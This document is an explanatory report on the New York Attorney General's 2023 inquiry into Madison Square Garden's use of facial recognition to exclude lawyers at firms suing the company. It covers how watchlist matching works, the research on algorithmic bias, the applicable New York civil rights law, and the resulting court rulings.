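# The New York Attorney General's 2023 inquiry into facial recognition at Madison Square Garden

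## How Madison Square Garden came to bar lawyers by their faces, 2018 to January 2023

On 24 January 2023, the office of New York Attorney General Letitia James wrote to Madison Square Garden Entertainment Corp. about its use of facial recognition, software that turns an image of a face into numbers and compares them with those of stored faces to suggest who the person is. The company had been using the software at its New York venues to identify lawyers whose firms were suing it, and its guards had turned those lawyers away even when they held tickets. James's office asked the company to justify the practice and explain how it was complying with the law. The outcome of the inquiry remains unknown. The courts, the state's liquor regulator and the legislature later took up the wider dispute.

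### The company and its cameras

MSG Entertainment, led by chief executive James L. Dolan, runs some of the best-known stages in the United States. According to its annual report, *Form 10-K* (2026), it has one venue in Chicago and four in New York: Madison Square Garden, an arena for up to about 21,000 people; a 5,600-seat theatre in the same complex; Radio City Music Hall, with about 6,000 seats; and the Beacon Theatre, with about 2,800. About 6.4 million people attended its events in the year to June 2026. The Garden's home teams, the Knicks (basketball) and the Rangers (ice hockey), belong to a sister company, MSG Sports.

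In April 2023, the company that James's office had written to became Sphere Entertainment and spun off the venues into a new company, which took the old name (MSG Entertainment, *Madison Square Garden Entertainment Corp. Completes Spin-Off from Sphere Entertainment Co*, 2023).

The public learned of the face scanning in March 2018 from a New York Times report, which the Star-Advertiser also ran as *Madison Square Garden has used face-scanning tech on guests*. Unnamed people familiar with the arena's security said that cameras captured visitors' faces and an algorithm compared them with a database of photographs. It was unclear when the system had been installed, and a spokeswoman declined to answer questions about it. The Free Speech Project's *Madison Square Garden's use of facial recognition technology to bar certain lawyers* (2023) later dated the start to January 2018, and Hill and Barbaro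 (2023), in *The 'Enemies List' at Madison Square Garden*, named that year's Grammy Awards as the first event.

MSG Entertainment has maintained, according to the Free Speech Project, that it mainly uses facial recognition software to identify potential security threats and to watch for people who have broken its rules before. Some experts doubted in 2018 that this would work well for a private business, which has no access to police watch lists. Michael Downing, a former deputy chief of the Los Angeles police who had moved into arena security, told the Star-Advertiser that the technology is "only as good as the database it is compared against." An arena can, however, use the staff pages on law firms' websites, which are open to anyone.

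### How a face check at the door works

Before the software can recognise a person, an operator has to enrol them by loading a photograph with their name and any other details the guards will need, such as an employer. The software finds the face in the picture, straightens and crops it, and passes it through a neural network, a program that has learned from very large numbers of labelled photographs which features of a person stay stable as the light and angle change. The network produces a template, typically a list of a few hundred numbers. Two templates should be much more alike if they come from the same person than if they come from different people. The stored faces make up the watchlist.

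At the entrance a camera films everyone who walks in, and the software makes a template of each face and scores its similarity to every template on the watchlist. A score above a threshold the operator has set raises an alert, usually with the stored photograph beside the live image. A guard then compares the two pictures, perhaps asks for identification, and decides whether to stop the visitor. Evan Greer, director of the digital rights group Fight for the Future, described the Radio City system as real-time matching of this sort in *She was denied entry to a Rockettes show* (2023), a National Public Radio story carried by Michigan Public.

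Such a system can make two kinds of error. A false match occurs when a stranger resembles someone on the watchlist closely enough to set off an alert. A missed match occurs when a listed person's score stays under the threshold, perhaps because of an old photograph, a hat or a turned head. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but adds missed ones, and lowering it does the reverse. False matches also increase with the length of the list. If *f* is the chance that a stranger wrongly matches one stored face, *N* the number of faces stored and *V* the number of visitors, a venue should expect about *V* × *N* × *f* false matches in an evening. With 20,000 visitors, 5,000 stored faces and a chance of one in a million (invented figures, not the Garden's), it should expect about 100 false matches. With only 100 stored faces, it should expect about two. Adding thousands of lawyers to a list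 of unruly fans therefore makes mistaken stops more likely for other visitors, unless the company raises the threshold.

The error rate of facial recognition at venue entrances is hard to determine. Jake Parker of the Security Industry Association, a trade body, told Michigan Public that the best 150 algorithms in the federal government's tests were more than 99 percent accurate across Black and white, male and female faces. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which runs the tests, said he appeared to have read its data correctly. It added that it had used dedicated lighting and cooperative participants, and would expect accuracy to fall without them. People hurrying through a lobby are not cooperative participants in that sense. A single accuracy figure also doesn't show how the errors divide between false and missed matches. Hannah Bloch-Wehba, a law professor at Texas A&M,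 said the technology tends to misidentify people of colour, particularly women of colour. In 2021, according to the Michigan Public story, a Detroit roller rink threw out a Black teenager because the software had mistaken her for someone who had been in a fight there.

Supplying the watchlist takes little effort. Greer told Michigan Public that a headshot from a company website can be enough. Most law firms publish well-lit frontal portraits of their lawyers, with names, and West Side Rag (2023), a neighbourhood news site, reported that MSG Entertainment had apparently scraped its pictures from the firms' own pages. Malone, in *Exclusionary Tech at Sports and Entertainment Venues*, describes software that identifies hundreds of lawyers from their profile pictures and suggests a match at once. A lawyer named Greenberg, whose firm represented a fan punched at a Rangers game, told West Side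 Rag that he found the idea of banning him laughable until he learned about the cameras, because he had thought nobody could enforce a ban at a public event.

According to Khan (2023), in *NYC's Madison Square Garden expels so many critics using facial-recognition software*, a company spokesperson wrote that its system "does not retain images of individuals", except for people it had already told to stay away and people whose past misconduct had marked them as a security risk. The software must still scan all visitors to find these people. The wording also places lawyers, who were told to stay away, on the same watchlist as people flagged for misconduct.

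### The memorandum of 28 July 2022

The company told the Associated Press that it had adopted the attorney ban in June 2022, but the memorandum setting out the policy is dated 28 July. The two-page memorandum, from MSG Entertainment and MSG Sports, has the subject line "Business Relationships with Counsel to Litigation Plaintiffs" and does not mention facial recognition. It entered the public record that October as an exhibit in a lawsuit, and the New York State Bar Association later reprinted it in a report, NYSBA (2023).

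Under the memorandum, the companies "reserve the right" to exclude from their venues any lawyer who represents a party suing them and every other lawyer at the same firm, including those who have nothing to do with the case. The companies may also refuse to sell these lawyers tickets or to let them use the staff who handle season memberships and group bookings. The Attorney General later estimated that the ban covered about 90 firms and thousands of lawyers.

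Besides the adversarial nature of lawsuits in general, the memorandum offers three reasons:

- Opposing lawyers might talk directly to the companies' employees, in breach of professional ethics rules.
- They might gather evidence on the premises and so get around discovery, the formal procedure by which the two sides of a lawsuit obtain information from each other.
- They might otherwise undermine or harm the companies' interests in the litigation.

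The first two describe a conceivable risk from lawyers working on a case, though those lawyers could buy a drink from a Garden bartender without learning anything useful. They are much weaker reasons for barring colleagues who aren't working on the case. The third is broad enough to cover almost anything.

The memorandum bases the companies' power to do this on the claim that tickets are "merely licenses revocable at will". A licence is permission to be on somebody else's property, which the owner can withdraw. The companies therefore concluded that they could remove a visitor "for any reason or no reason at all", though they conceded that the law forbids some grounds for refusing to sell a ticket. Whether New York law gives a concert hall that much freedom became the main question in court.

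The memorandum also contains a safeguard against claims of retaliation. Laws against discrimination commonly forbid punishing someone for filing or supporting a complaint, and a firm suing the Garden on behalf of a harassed employee might well argue that a ban does this. The companies therefore promised that their legal department would examine each lawsuit and consider whether excluding its lawyers would break any such federal, state or local law. The memorandum does not identify the kinds of claim that would exempt a firm. Spokespeople later left out the case-by-case review and described the ban as "a straightforward policy" that keeps out attorneys from firms in active litigation, which sounds much more like a blanket rule than a discretionary power.

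If the legal department decided to go ahead, it would send its reasons and a list of the venues to the opposing lawyers and, where applicable, to the managing partners of their firms. Lawyers who could prove they had bought tickets before the letter arrived could ask for a refund of the established price, either for their whole party or for themselves alone. If they asked only for their own refund, the rest of the party could still go in.

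### Hutcher, Conlon and the others

Larry Hutcher had held Knicks season tickets since 1976. In 2022 he became lead counsel for 24 ticket resellers suing the Garden under a state law on ticket sales. Two weeks later he received a letter barring him and nearly 60 lawyers at his firm, Davidoff Hutcher & Citron, from every venue and revoking season tickets he had already paid to renew, according to Fortune's *Lawyer trolls Knicks for 'playoff droughts, postseason failures, and coaching musical chairs'* (2022), an Associated Press story. He sued in October.

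His complaint disputed the first reason in the memorandum. He argued that a conversation at a game could matter only if the employee knew about the lawsuit and had the authority to bind the company, and that very few employees meet both conditions. He said such a meeting was less likely than the Knicks winning the championship that year. The company replied that it had "both a right and obligation to protect itself during litigation procedures". Dolan had banned people from the Garden before, including the former Knicks player Charles Oakley, who had criticised him.

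Hutcher's ban arrived by post, but other lawyers learned of theirs at the venue. In October, guards removed Barbara Hart and her husband from a Brandi Carlile concert on their wedding anniversary; her firm was bringing a class action against the company, according to The Fader's *Madison Square Garden uses facial recognition tech to scan for legal adversaries* (2022). The Free Speech Project lists two more cases. Alexis Majano had to leave a Knicks game in November because his firm represented a man injured at a Billy Joel concert. In December, Nicolette Landi missed a Mariah Carey concert because of a client's claim about a fall on the Garden's stairs. Her boyfriend had bought her the ticket for her birthday.

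Kelly Conlon's case drew more attention than any of these. On the weekend after Thanksgiving 2022, she took her daughter's Girl Scout troop to the Christmas show of the Rockettes, Radio City's dance company. According to Belanger's *MSG defends using facial recognition to kick lawyer out of Rockettes show*, she had just passed the metal detector when she heard a warning over the speakers about a woman in a grey scarf. "Our recognition picked you up," the guards told her. They asked her to confirm her identity, although by her account they already knew her name and employer. They then showed her that she was on an "attorney exclusion list". The girls went in while Conlon waited outside, in the rain according to NYSBA.

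Her firm, Davis, Saperstein & Salomon of New Jersey, was suing a restaurant that MSG Entertainment owned. Conlon told NBC New York that she had no part in that case and did not practise law in New York, in an interview quoted by the ABA Journal's *Girl Scouts mom is ousted from Rockettes show*. The company did not dispute this, but said that its policy applied to every lawyer at such a firm and that it had told the firm so twice. The notices went out on 28 October and 14 November 2022, according to NYSBA. They weaken any claim that the firm had no warning, but they do not establish that Conlon had seen one, because the memorandum provides for letters to opposing counsel and managing partners, not to each associate. They also do not explain how her attending the Rockettes show could have endangered the company's position in the lawsuit.

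Nobody has suggested that the software misidentified her, and it worked as its owner intended. Parker told Michigan Public that the case showed a security benefit, because a system able to pick out one excluded person could also catch a violent man who comes to a workplace in defiance of a restraining order. Critics objected to the list itself, and better cameras would only have caught more of the lawyers on it.

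### The lawmakers' protests

On 22 December 2022, the state senator Liz Krueger asked New York's alcohol regulator to investigate whether the company was breaking the terms of its liquor licence (Krueger, 2022, *Letter from Sen. Krueger to the State Liquor Authority*). She argued that a licensed business has very few lawful reasons to refuse to serve the public, and that disliking someone is not one of them.

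On 15 January 2023 the state senator Brad Hoylman-Sigal led a rally outside the Garden with Krueger, two other senators, two members of the State Assembly, a city councillor and privacy campaigners. The officials and Congressman Jerry Nadler also wrote to Dolan. They told him to use the technology only for security and to adopt a written policy for destroying biometric data, and they asked him to consider giving up the technology altogether, according to Stiffler (2023), in *Electeds Demand MSG Entertainment Discontinue Facial Recognition, Destroy Biometric Data*. They also reminded him that government gave the company a state tax abatement worth about $43 million a year, a city permit that would expire in 2023, and its liquor licences.

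They turned to permits and tax breaks partly because they were unsure of the law. "We don't have adequate legislation," Hoylman-Sigal said at the rally, according to the West Side Spirit's *Politicians and Activists Blast Dolan* (2023). The speakers also disagreed about what the law should be. Albert Fox Cahn of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project wanted facial recognition outlawed. Senator Brian Kavanagh would not go that far because he thought the police had good uses for it, but he called the Garden's use an abuse. Krueger worried that other companies would copy Dolan's policy.

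Four days later Hoylman-Sigal's office told Stiffler that it had heard nothing from the company beyond its public statements. Tony Simone, a newly elected Assembly member who had spoken at the rally, was due to drop the ceremonial puck at a Rangers game on 26 January, on a night of outreach to gay fans. The company withdrew the invitation after the rally, according to *Senators Hoylman-Sigal & Krueger and Assembly Member Simone Introduce Bill* (Hoylman-Sigal, 2023). On 23 January Simone and the two senators introduced a bill to stop sports venues from turning away people with valid tickets. MSG Entertainment answered that they were siding with "attorneys representing ticket scalpers and other money grabbers", Khan reported. The Attorney General's letter went out on 24 January.

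## What the Attorney General's letter said and what law it relied on

Kyle Rapiñan, a lawyer in the Attorney General's Civil Rights Bureau, signed the two-page letter, which NYSBA later reprinted in full. He addressed it to MSG Entertainment's general counsel, Jamal Haughton, and other company lawyers. He wrote that his office had "reviewed reports" that the company was using facial recognition to keep out all lawyers at firms in litigation against it, even those with season tickets. He also took his estimate of how many firms and lawyers the ban covered from those reports. Nothing in the letter suggests that the office had interviewed anyone or seen the company's records.

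Rapiñan asked for a reply by 13 February, 20 days later. He wanted the company to justify the policy and list everything it was doing to obey the law and keep facial recognition from causing discrimination. He did not ask it to end the ban, identify the software it used or say whose faces were on the watchlist.

The letter said the policy "may violate" the state's Civil Rights Law and city, state and federal laws against discrimination and retaliation. It was much more definite that the policy ran counter to the "spirit and purpose" of those laws, but that alone is not grounds for a lawsuit.

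James was blunter in public than in the letter. Her office released the letter on Wednesday 25 January, the day after its date, with a statement "urging MSG Entertainment to reverse this policy", according to JURIST's *NY attorney general* (2023). Only the press statement called for the ban to be dropped. CBS News' *New York Attorney General Letitia James says Madison Square Garden lawyer ban* quotes her as saying that the company "cannot fight their legal battles in their own arenas". James added that ticket holders should not have to worry about being wrongly turned away "based on their appearance". That description would fit someone the software had misidentified, but it fits Kelly Conlon badly, because the guards at Radio City turned her away over her employer and used her face only to identify her.

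Rapiñan cited Section 40-b of the Civil Rights Law, the state Human Rights Law and the city Human Rights Law. He mentioned federal law but named no federal statute.

### The ticket holder's right under Section 40-b

Section 40-b protects people because they hold a ticket. The New York State Senate's *Wrongful refusal of admission to and ejection from places of public entertainment* (2014) bars the venues it lists from refusing anyone over 21 who presents a ticket a reasonable time before a performance, or ejecting them during it, even if the venue offers a refund. Venues may still turn away people whose conduct or speech there is abusive or offensive, or whose actions there might lead to a breach of the peace.

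This makes it the most useful provision for an excluded lawyer, who does not have to prove prejudice or guess at the company's motives. Once she shows that she had a valid ticket and was refused entry, the company must rely on an exception, and there is none for lawsuits. The exception for bad behaviour covers conduct "thereat or therein", meaning at the venue, so it does not apply to a colleague's court filing elsewhere. The section is also hard to reconcile with the company's July 2022 memorandum, which treated tickets as permissions it could revoke at will and offered excluded lawyers refunds.

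The weakness of Section 40-b is its list of venues, which includes "legitimate theatres" (those that stage live drama), burlesque theatres, music halls, opera houses, concert halls and circuses, but not arenas or stadiums. Rapiñan's summary made the list look more open than it is by adding "such as" and "etc.", which are not in the statute. Conlon, who had come to see the Rockettes at a music hall, fits the text easily, but Alexis Majano, whom guards removed from a Knicks game, does not. The Garden holds concerts on some nights and basketball on others, and the company and the banned lawyers were already fighting in court over what that meant.

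The section also leaves the company free to refuse to sell a lawyer a ticket, a power the memorandum reserved too.

### Discrimination law and the profession of lawyer

The discrimination provisions apply to far more venues but prohibit far fewer reasons for exclusion. Section 296(2) of the state's Executive Law applies to any "place of public accommodation, resort or amusement". The city's definition covers New York City providers of goods, services or facilities "of any kind", except genuinely private clubs. Both laws apply to Knicks games.

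Both laws, however, forbid exclusion only for listed traits. The state's list for public accommodations, as given in the New York State Senate's *Unlawful discriminatory practices* (2025), covers race, colour, creed and national origin; sex, sexual orientation and gender identity or expression; disability; marital, military and immigration or citizenship status; and having been a victim of domestic violence. The city's list, in the text New York City (2021) published before the letter, was similar but also included age and partnership status. The city has since added height and weight. Neither list includes occupation.

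A New York trial judge considered almost exactly this gap in *Kramarsky v. Stahl Management* (Greenfield, 1977). Judith Pierce, a Black divorced woman who was general counsel to the city's Commission on Human Rights, said a landlord had refused her a flat because of her race, sex and marital status. The landlord replied that he simply did not want a tenant who knew her rights so well. Greenfield found "nothing illegal in a landlord discriminating against lawyers as a group", and said a landlord could equally refuse singers for their noise or bald men for their supposedly wild parties. He declined to keep the flat vacant while Pierce's complaint went ahead.

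This was a preliminary ruling about housing, and it would not bind a higher court. Its reasoning still applies to a concert hall, because in both settings state law lets a business refuse customers for any reason the law does not list as prohibited. The city's law supports the same conclusion. Under New York City's *Title 8 Text of the Law*, landlords may no longer refuse a residential tenant because of occupation, but the section on public accommodations has no such rule. It is difficult to argue that lawmakers who listed occupation in one section meant to include it in the other without saying so.

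The discrimination provisions could still apply if the company enforced the ban unevenly, for instance by turning away Black lawyers and admitting white ones, but Rapiñan did not allege that. The discrimination argument is the weakest part of the letter as a challenge to the attorney ban itself.

### Retaliation and the fear of losing lawyers

Section 296(7) of the state law forbids a business to retaliate against anyone because that person opposed a practice the law prohibits, or "filed a complaint, testified, or assisted in any proceeding" under it. Lawyers call such conduct protected activity. A lawyer who represents a harassed employee is plausibly assisting in such a proceeding. The city's retaliation provision, section 8-107(7), as Rapiñan quoted it, also covers acts "reasonably likely to deter a person from engaging in protected activity".

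He argued mainly that some lawyers may decline legitimate cases against the Garden, including claims of sexual harassment and job discrimination, if taking them means losing access to the venue. The breadth of the ban makes this more plausible, because a partner who sues the Garden for one client gives up Knicks games for everyone at her firm, including colleagues who may care less about the client than she does. Larry Hutcher's whole firm had lost access over his ticket-resale case.

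NYSBA also noted that a season-ticket holder may already have paid thousands of dollars when a potential client calls. It asked what would happen if an airline, a hospital system or the only nearby food shop adopted the same policy, which would be much more serious than a missed concert. But neither Rapiñan nor NYSBA named a firm that had turned down a case because of the Garden's ban, and Hutcher responded by suing the company again. The city's wording helps the argument because it covers acts that are likely to deter people, without requiring proof that anybody gave up.

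Rapiñan also suggested that the company might be encouraging people to drop their lawsuits so that they could attend events again. This fits the policy less well, because the memorandum bars the lawyers but does not cover their clients. An employee suing over harassment could apparently still attend events, even though her lawyer could not.

In a hypothetical case, the company turns away two lawyers, both over 21 and holding valid tickets. One represents ticket resellers, as Hutcher did. The other represents a Garden employee who has filed a sexual harassment complaint under the state and city human rights laws.

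| Provision | Lawyer for the ticket resellers | Lawyer for the harassed employee |
|---|---|---|
| Section 40-b, at a Radio City concert | Protects her | Protects her |
| Section 40-b, at a Knicks game | Probably no help | Probably no help |
| Discrimination (296(2) and 8-107(4)) | No help, unless the real reason was a listed trait | No help, unless the real reason was a listed trait |
| Retaliation (296(7) and 8-107(7)) | No help, because a dispute over ticket sales is not a discrimination complaint | A plausible claim, at any of the New York City venues |

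The company could still answer the harassment lawyer's claim by saying that it bars all opposing lawyers alike, so it did not exclude her because of the discrimination complaint. She could reply that the memorandum requires the legal department to examine each lawsuit for this problem before it bans anyone, so the company would have known what her case was about when it excluded her. A colleague of hers who handles only tax matters would have a weaker claim under the state law, because he has not assisted in a discrimination complaint. He might have a stronger claim under the city law, because banning him could put pressure on her.

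A company representative told CBS News that the policy had never applied to lawyers for plaintiffs alleging sexual harassment or employment discrimination. If that is true, the retaliation provisions would hardly have applied. The memorandum's promise to respect retaliation laws gives the claim some support. The lawsuits behind the exclusions of Hutcher, Majano and Nicolette Landi, which concerned ticket resale and personal injuries, are at least consistent with it. Rapiñan did not ask for a list of the banned firms and their cases, which would have settled the matter.

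### The evidence on bias

Rapiñan's last concern was the software itself. He wrote that research suggested it "may be plagued with biases and false positives" against women and people of colour. A false positive is the same as a false match. His footnote cited a 2020 news article in *Nature* and *Gender Shades*, a 2018 study by the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru.

Buolamwini and Gebru collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries and grouped them by skin type and gender. They ran the pictures through commercial programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that labeled each face as male or female. Each program mislabeled at most 0.8 percent of the lighter-skinned men, but between 20.8 percent (Microsoft) and 34.7 percent (IBM) of the darker-skinned women.

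The study tested gender classifiers, which label a single face without comparing it to a watchlist, so the 34.7 percent figure doesn't measure how often a system at an arena door would mistake one person for another. The study is still good evidence that commercial face software could work much worse for some groups than for others, and that its makers had either not noticed or not fixed this.

Better evidence was available in *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3*, a study of 189 algorithms by Patrick Grother, Mei Ngan and Kayee Hanaoka, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2019. In one-to-one matching, which checks whether two pictures show the same person, false matches were often 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones, depending on the algorithm. Women also had more false matches than men, but the gap was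 smaller. In searches of a whole database, which are closer to what the Garden does, false match rates were higher for African American women. Some algorithms showed no such gap in those searches, and the fairest were also among the most accurate.

A high overall accuracy figure can conceal differences of this size. An algorithm that wrongly matches one in 100,000 strangers from one group and one in 10,000 from another is more than 99 percent accurate for both. If a tenth of an arena's visitors belong to a group with ten times the false match rate of other visitors, that group would receive slightly more than half of all false alerts. A guard can correct many of these mistakes by comparing the pictures and checking identification, but the visitor has still been stopped when most of the crowd was not.

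Whether such a pattern would be illegal is less clear than the letter implies. A business that wrongly stops more Black visitors because of faulty software has not obviously refused them "because of" race. A claimant would probably have to argue disparate impact, a theory under which a neutral practice can be unlawful if it falls more heavily on a protected group. New York City's law seems to allow that argument, because it exempts some standardised tests used by schools from its disparate impact rules for public accommodations, and the exemption would be pointless if the rules did not otherwise apply there. State law is less certain. By December 2025 the New York State Senate text had express rules on discriminatory effect for housing and employment but none for public accommodations, though each of the new rules includes a statement that it is not intended to narrow the law elsewhere.

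Rapiñan's request for compliance efforts covered two problems that need different remedies: possible bias in the software and the ban on attorneys. The software had correctly identified the people whose exclusion caused the outcry, so even with an unbiased algorithm the company would still have been turning away ticket holders at Radio City in apparent breach of Section 40-b. Dropping the attorney ban would not have corrected any bias in the software, which the company could have kept using to look for banned fans.

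### What the office could have done instead

The letter was a request. Rapiñan cited no power to compel an answer, set no penalty for not replying, and closed by thanking the company for its cooperation. In several circumstances, the Attorney General can instead issue a subpoena, a legal order to hand over documents or give evidence.

Her most important power for this case comes from section 63(12) of the Executive Law, which applies when a business engages in "repeated fraudulent or illegal acts". The section dates from 1956 and was fairly obscure until James used it against Donald Trump, according to *Understanding New York Executive Law § 63 (12) and its Potential Impact* (Allen and Vacco, 2024). She had also used it against nursing homes and debt relief companies. It lets the Attorney General ask a court, on five days' notice, for an order stopping the conduct, along with restitution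 and damages (New York State Senate, *General duties*, 2025). She may issue subpoenas in connection with such a case.

The threshold for "repeated" conduct under section 63(12) is low, since conduct that affects more than one person is enough. Turning two lawyers away from two Radio City concerts might qualify. The Attorney General would still have to show that each refusal was illegal, so her case would share any weaknesses of the underlying laws. A case based on Section 40-b would be fairly strong for the theatres but doubtful for basketball games. A case based on retaliation would need an excluded lawyer with a discrimination case.

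At the request of the State Division of Human Rights, the Attorney General can also bring a civil action to enforce the discrimination laws. She can settle without suing by accepting an "assurance of discontinuance", a business's formal promise to stop a practice. If the business later breaks the promise, the breach counts as initial proof that it violated the law, which the business would then have to rebut.

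A letter requires far fewer resources than any of these, and it can be useful even to an office that expects to sue. A written reply commits the company to an explanation that investigators can compare with documents they obtain later. MSG Entertainment had good reason to answer carefully, though the letter did not require it to answer.

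## How the company answered and what the courts decided, 2023 and 2024

The company first answered on 26 January 2023, the day after Attorney General James released the letter, when James Dolan gave an interview to Fox 5, a New York television station. *MSG Entertainment, Dolan maintain facial recognition commitment as criticism ramps up* (Ridley, 2023) quotes the interview at length. Dolan said that facial recognition was "just the technology" and that the real dispute was over "our policy of not letting attorneys who are suing us into our building". He said those attorneys would be "very much welcome back" once they had finished suing.

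The company may also have sent Rapiñan a formal reply by 13 February, but neither side has published one. NYSBA reprinted his letter that November and described what had happened since, without mentioning a reply. The best guide to the company's position is therefore what it said in public and in court.

### Dolan's case for the ban

Dolan argued mainly that property owners can decide whom to serve, as bakeries and restaurants do, and that the Bill of Rights protects that choice. Simone and the two senators had just introduced a bill to open sports venues to anyone with a valid ticket. Dolan thought it would be "completely illegal".

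Much of this is a fair account of New York law, which generally lets a business turn customers away for any reason that no statute forbids. A company in litigation also has a better reason than most, because the opposing lawyers are seeking money from it, and few people would expect a shopkeeper to serve someone who was suing him. The ban ends when the lawsuit does. In a statement after the interview, the company also repeated that it exempted lawyers bringing claims of sexual harassment or employment discrimination.

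The constitutional argument is much weaker. Anti-discrimination law already limits whom a bakery may refuse. Section 40-b, which requires theatres and concert halls to admit adults with tickets, was in force by 1942, when a court had to decide whether it covered a baseball ground. If the state can require this of concert halls, it can probably require it of arenas.

Dolan also defended the policy as if it were narrower than it was. He and the company both spoke of attorneys who had sued, but the ban covered their colleagues too, including Kelly Conlon, who had not sued anybody.

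The company also cited security, its usual explanation for the cameras. Security is a good reason to look for people who have been violent at earlier events, but it doesn't explain the attorney ban. In Ridley's reporting, neither Dolan nor the company suggested that a lawyer in the audience was dangerous. They also didn't answer Rapiñan's question about how the company would keep the software from discriminating. Dolan was right that the ban and the technology are separate, since guards could enforce a ban by checking everyone's identification. But checking 20,000 people would be very slow, and the cameras made the policy practical.

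His sharpest remarks were about the State Liquor Authority, which was threatening the company's licence. He promised to stop alcohol sales for a night, perhaps at a Rangers game, and to put up signs telling fans who wanted a drink to call or email the agency's chief executive. He added that he had been sober for 29 years and didn't need the liquor.

The company made one concession. According to NYSBA, on 5 February it lifted the ban for lawyers in cases against Tao Group Hospitality, its chain of about three dozen restaurants and clubs, which it was looking to sell. Conlon's firm had been suing a restaurant the company owned, so the exemption may have covered her, but it did not help Larry Hutcher. The memorandum's warnings about improper evidence-gathering do not explain the exemption well, because planning to sell restaurants does not change what an opposing lawyer might try to learn at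 a hockey game.

### The injunction of November 2022

A judge had already rejected the property argument, at least for concerts, before Dolan made it on television. Hutcher and nearly 60 colleagues had sued in the state Supreme Court for New York County, which is a trial court. Justice Lyle Frank ruled on 14 November 2022 (*Hutcher v Madison Sq. Garden Entertainment Corp*, 2022). He accepted that the owners of private venues can ordinarily exclude people, but read Section 40-b as a clear exception. So he granted a preliminary injunction, which applies while a case continues, requiring the company to admit people who presented valid tickets for concerts and plays once the doors had opened to the public. The injunction did not cover sporting events, because the section does not list them.

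A plaintiff who wants such an order has to show irreparable harm, meaning harm that money cannot repair. Frank found that missing a show at Radio City Music Hall met this test, because there is only one such hall and a missed performance there cannot be replaced. He saw "no rational basis for the policy" of banning lawyers except to discourage them from suing, and he did not believe that an opposing lawyer could damage the company's case by sitting in a crowd of thousands.

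His order still let the company refuse to sell tickets to the lawyers and revoke their tickets at any time until they presented them at the door. Hutcher's side had by then mostly stopped contesting those powers. TicketNews' *MSG Says Opposing Lawyers Still Banned, Despite Judge Ruling* (2022) reports that on the day of the order, the company declared in a letter that it had already revoked the banned lawyers' tickets, so that none of them could arrive with a valid one. Hutcher answered by quoting Kathaleen McCormick, a Delaware judge hearing a shareholder lawsuit against the company, who had called the attorney ban "the stupidest thing" she had ever read.

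Frank issued a clarifying order on 18 November. Read (2022) reported in *NY Judge Limits Madison Square Garden Atty Ban* that the company could not revoke concert tickets after the doors opened.

### A right to enter, but no order to open the door

Both sides appealed. On 28 March 2023, five judges of the Appellate Division, First Department, ruled unanimously in *Hutcher v Madison Sq. Garden Entertainment Corp*. They rejected the company's interpretation of Section 40-b but agreed with it about which remedies a court can order.

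The judges agreed with Frank that the company had to admit the lawyers to concerts and plays if they arrived after opening time with valid tickets. They also agreed that this right did not extend to sporting events, citing the statute's list of venues and earlier cases, including the one about the baseball ground. They wrote that the Garden is covered only "when it is being used for an enumerated purpose", so the right of entry depends on the event. The judges declined a trial lawyers' association's request to treat the company as a common carrier, a business such as a railway that has much less freedom to refuse customers.

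The judges then cancelled the injunction. Section 41 of the Civil Rights Law sets a penalty for breaking Section 40-b, of $100 to $500 according to NYSBA. Quoting a 1915 case, the judges applied an old rule that when a statute creates a right and specifies the remedy, a plaintiff can have only that remedy. They added that a money remedy would in any case undermine the claim of irreparable harm. This reason is less convincing than the first, because the judges did not answer Frank's point that $500 does not bring back a missed performance.

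In this decision, the judges held that the company had no right to keep opposing lawyers out of concerts, and on that issue the lawyers lost only the injunction. Malone wrongly describes the decision as upholding the company's right to exclude them from concerts as well as games.

Suppose a banned lawyer has a ticket to a concert at the Garden. She arrives after the doors open, and the company has not revoked her ticket. If the guards refuse her, the company breaks Section 40-b and she can sue for a penalty of $100 to $500. A judge might add the price of the ticket. She cannot use Section 40-b to get a court order admitting her to that concert or the next one.

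On Saturday the guards may turn her away at the same door, and Section 40-b gives her no remedy. She may be able to recover her $300 under the company's refund policy. She would need some other law, such as the ban on retaliation, to win anything in court.

Even Friday's remedy would cost the company little. If the company turned 100 lawyers away from concerts, and each sued and won the maximum, the penalties would total $50,000. The company might accept that expense if it believed the ban discouraged even one serious lawsuit.

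The judges did not consider whether the Attorney General could obtain the injunction that Hutcher had lost. Their reasoning concerned people suing under the Civil Rights Law. Section 63(12) of the Executive Law allows her to ask a court to stop a business's repeated illegal acts. She would have a good argument that the limit on private plaintiffs does not bind her, and for concerts she could cite the judges' reading of Section 40-b to show illegality. The company could reply that lawmakers intended a small fixed penalty to be the only one for this offence. Nobody knows which argument would win, because there is no public sign that James brought such a case.

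### Myron Rabij's $662.35

In April 2023, soon after the injunction was lifted, Myron Rabij, a lawyer at Hutcher's firm, went to the Hulu Theater, the smaller hall in the Garden complex, with a ticket. The facial recognition system identified him. Harold Weidenfeld, one of the company's senior lawyers, then allegedly escorted him out personally, according to Brooklyn Eagle's *Caught in the act*. Weidenfeld was a defendant in Hutcher's lawsuit, and Rapiñan had addressed the January letter to him and the general counsel.

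The company argued that Rabij's ticket was invalid because it had revoked every ticket the banned lawyers held or might ever acquire. Frank rejected this on 26 June, in an order that NYSBA reprinted. He wrote that a revocation had to specify the date, time and seat, or Section 40-b would become "a nullity". Otherwise a concert hall could get around the right to enter with a valid ticket by cancelling in advance all the tickets of anyone it disliked. Frank found that the company had "continually knowingly violated the law" and awarded Rabij $662.35, the maximum penalty plus the cost of the ticket.

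On the same day, Frank dismissed most of the firm's other claims. One relied on a law against using people's pictures for advertising or trade without their consent. The lawyers argued that the company profited from their photographs because the ban helped it obtain favourable settlements. Frank rejected the argument, but a federal court soon considered a similar one.

The resellers' lawsuit that had caused the ban was over by the autumn. In September Hutcher told the appeal court that his firm did not oppose reversing Rabij's award, which ABA Journal's *Lawsuits challenging Madison Square Garden's lawyer ban are abating; only 2 remain* rounds to $600. He said he cared more about letting his colleagues see the Christmas show at Radio City than about continuing the dispute. This partly supports critics' fear that lawyers would trade legal claims for access to the venues, although Hutcher gave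 up his own firm's claim, not a client's.

The company still wanted a ruling because Frank's decisions might count against it in related cases. The Appellate Division, First Department, ruled on 7 December 2023 in a second decision called *Hutcher v Madison Sq. Garden Entertainment Corp* (2023). The judges reversed Rabij's award of $662.35 as premature, because when Frank granted it the company had not yet answered the amended complaint and its motion to dismiss was still pending. But they upheld Frank's refusal to dismiss the Section 40-b claims, which was the second appeal ruling against the company's reading of the statute.

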